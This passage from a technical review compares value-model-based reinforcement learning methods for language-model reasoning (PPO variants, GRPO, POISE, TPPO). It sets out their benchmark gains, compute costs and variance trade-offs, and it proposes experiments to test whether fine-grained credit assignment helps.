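| GRPO | 50.22% | 49.96% |
| RLOO | 49.93% | |
| VC-PPO | 50.39% | 50.85% |
| Value model that reasons | 51.90% | |

The new method has only one run. Its score is 0.7 points above the best VC-PPO run and 1.9 above the GRPO average, while runs of the same method differed by up to about 0.8. So it is probably better, by a small margin. Compared with VC-PPO's average, the whole gain came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small sets of competition problems. On the other four tests, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

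VC-PPO may also have been at a disadvantage because Shan and colleagues used λ = 1 for the policy, which Yuan and colleagues had found to be more than 12 points worse than 0.99. This setting also limits how much accurate value predictions can help. In the researchers' example, the policy wrongly dismissed a valid solution, and the prediction dropped from 0.6 to 0.1. With λ = 1, the wrong step gets an advantage of −0.6, but the sound steps before it get large penalties too. A lower λ would make better use of a value model whose prediction drops at the mistake.

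### What finer credit costs

Shan and colleagues also worked out how much arithmetic each method needs. For a model with P parameters, generating T tokens takes about 2PT operations, processing them again takes 2PT, and training on them takes 6PT. GRPO does all three with the policy, which takes 10PT in total. Processing the same tokens with a value model of the same size and training it on them adds 8PT.

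| Method | Cost per iteration (GRPO = 1) | Whole run with preparation (GRPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 |
| PPO | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| VC-PPO | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Value model that reasons | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| VinePPO | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The reasoning value model thus uses 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO, and its gain of about two points over GRPO took 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO. GRPO had levelled off by then, so running it for longer might not have closed the gap. The researchers did not test using the same computation for more responses per prompt or a larger policy instead. They calculate that making 10 predictions in a long response instead of 33 would reduce the computation per iteration to 2.4 times GRPO's, but they did not train a policy that way.

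VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60% as many update steps, but by the same calculation, if each step takes 1.8 times as much computation, the total is 1.08 times DAPO's, before counting the value pretraining. VAPO may compare better on actual training time, because both methods spend much of it generating long responses. Smaller value models would also add less computation. Two with 1.7 billion parameters would add only about 19% to the computation for a 14-billion-parameter policy.

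Some of the best results for the same amount of compute come from value models that give every token in a response the same credit. *SPPO*, for example, trained several times as fast as GRPO. Choi and colleagues found that POISE outperformed both DAPO and RLOO with equal computing budgets on six kinds of task, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. POISE draws two responses per prompt and predicts the baseline for each from the policy's internal states during the other, so the baseline does not bias the gradient. RLOO also used two responses in this comparison, but took each one's baseline from the other's reward, so POISE's improvement over RLOO comes from predicting the baseline.

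Choi and colleagues explain the advantage over larger groups with a formula for the noise in one update. If a batch has B responses, m for each prompt, and the baselines are equally good whatever m is, then:

variance = (within-prompt variance + m × between-prompt variance) / B

With a fixed batch size, more responses per prompt mean fewer different prompts, so the batch represents the range of tasks less well. A value model can supply a baseline without a large group, which should favour fewer responses per prompt. However, *VAPO* reported 60% with 16 responses per prompt and 55% with one. The formula covers only the noise in a single update, and leaves out anything the policy gains from training on good and bad answers to the same problem together.

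A value model can therefore be worth training even if it doesn't distinguish between tokens. Assigning credit more finely can also help without a value model. Hu and colleagues found that ProbePO remained more accurate than GRPO with equal training time. The evidence is weakest for PPO's original premise, that a value model is worth training because it estimates the value of individual tokens.

### Preferences and agents

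Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. ByteDance trained policies with 32 billion parameters, but the other groups mostly trained policies with 14 billion or fewer, usually with one run per method.

For learned reward models, the most useful comparison is still Ahmadian and colleagues' work on summaries and dialogue, where a value model did no better than a moving average of recent rewards. VC-PPO's value pretraining, published a year later, might have changed that result. Newer designs do not transfer directly. TPPO, for example, assumes that a response either succeeds or fails, while a reward model's score can take any value. A reply's score may also depend more on its overall tone and completeness than on one decisive step, in which case finer-grained credit assignment would help less.

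Long agent tasks should suit value models better. Each attempt takes a lot of compute, which makes large groups harder to sample, and a single bad action can ruin hours of work. Wang and colleagues come closest to this setting with a 9-billion-parameter model that solved scientific programming problems over several turns, with responses of up to 20,000 tokens. TPPO averaged 72.2% over five programming tests and PPO 65.2%. PPO training lowered the model's score on two of the five (from 61.9% to 57.6%, and from 94.7% to 93.5%), so part of TPPO's lead came from avoiding these drops. They did not compare TPPO with GRPO. Some agent tasks also allow finer credit assignment by other means. Shan and colleagues mention GiGPO, which uses the fact that different attempts at a task often pass through the same state.

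### Experiments that would settle the two questions

To test whether value models can tell which tokens matter, researchers could freeze a policy at several stages of training and have it write different next steps from the same prefix. Sampling several hundred continuations of each step would show which steps changed the chance of success. Researchers should then compare the size of these changes with the value model's predictions, especially for steps that mattered a lot, because checking only the direction counts large and small changes equally. The test should cover value models from ordinary PPO runs as well as carefully pretrained ones, and include a learned reward model.

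Testing whether finer credit assignment improves the policy requires a different experiment. Three policies would share one value model and differ only in how they use its predictions. The first would use only the prediction for the prompt, and the second would use the predictions at every token, with λ tuned. The third would use the same token advantages as the second, but shuffled within each response, to test whether their placement matters. A fourth policy would replace the value model with values estimated by heavy sampling, however much compute that took. If the fourth did no better than the first, a more accurate value model would not help either, and researchers could stop trying to build one for that task.

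GRPO should run alongside, with the same total computation (including any pretraining) and equally careful tuning. Three to five runs of each method would be enough to detect a difference of one point, because repeated runs of one method in Shan and colleagues' experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.
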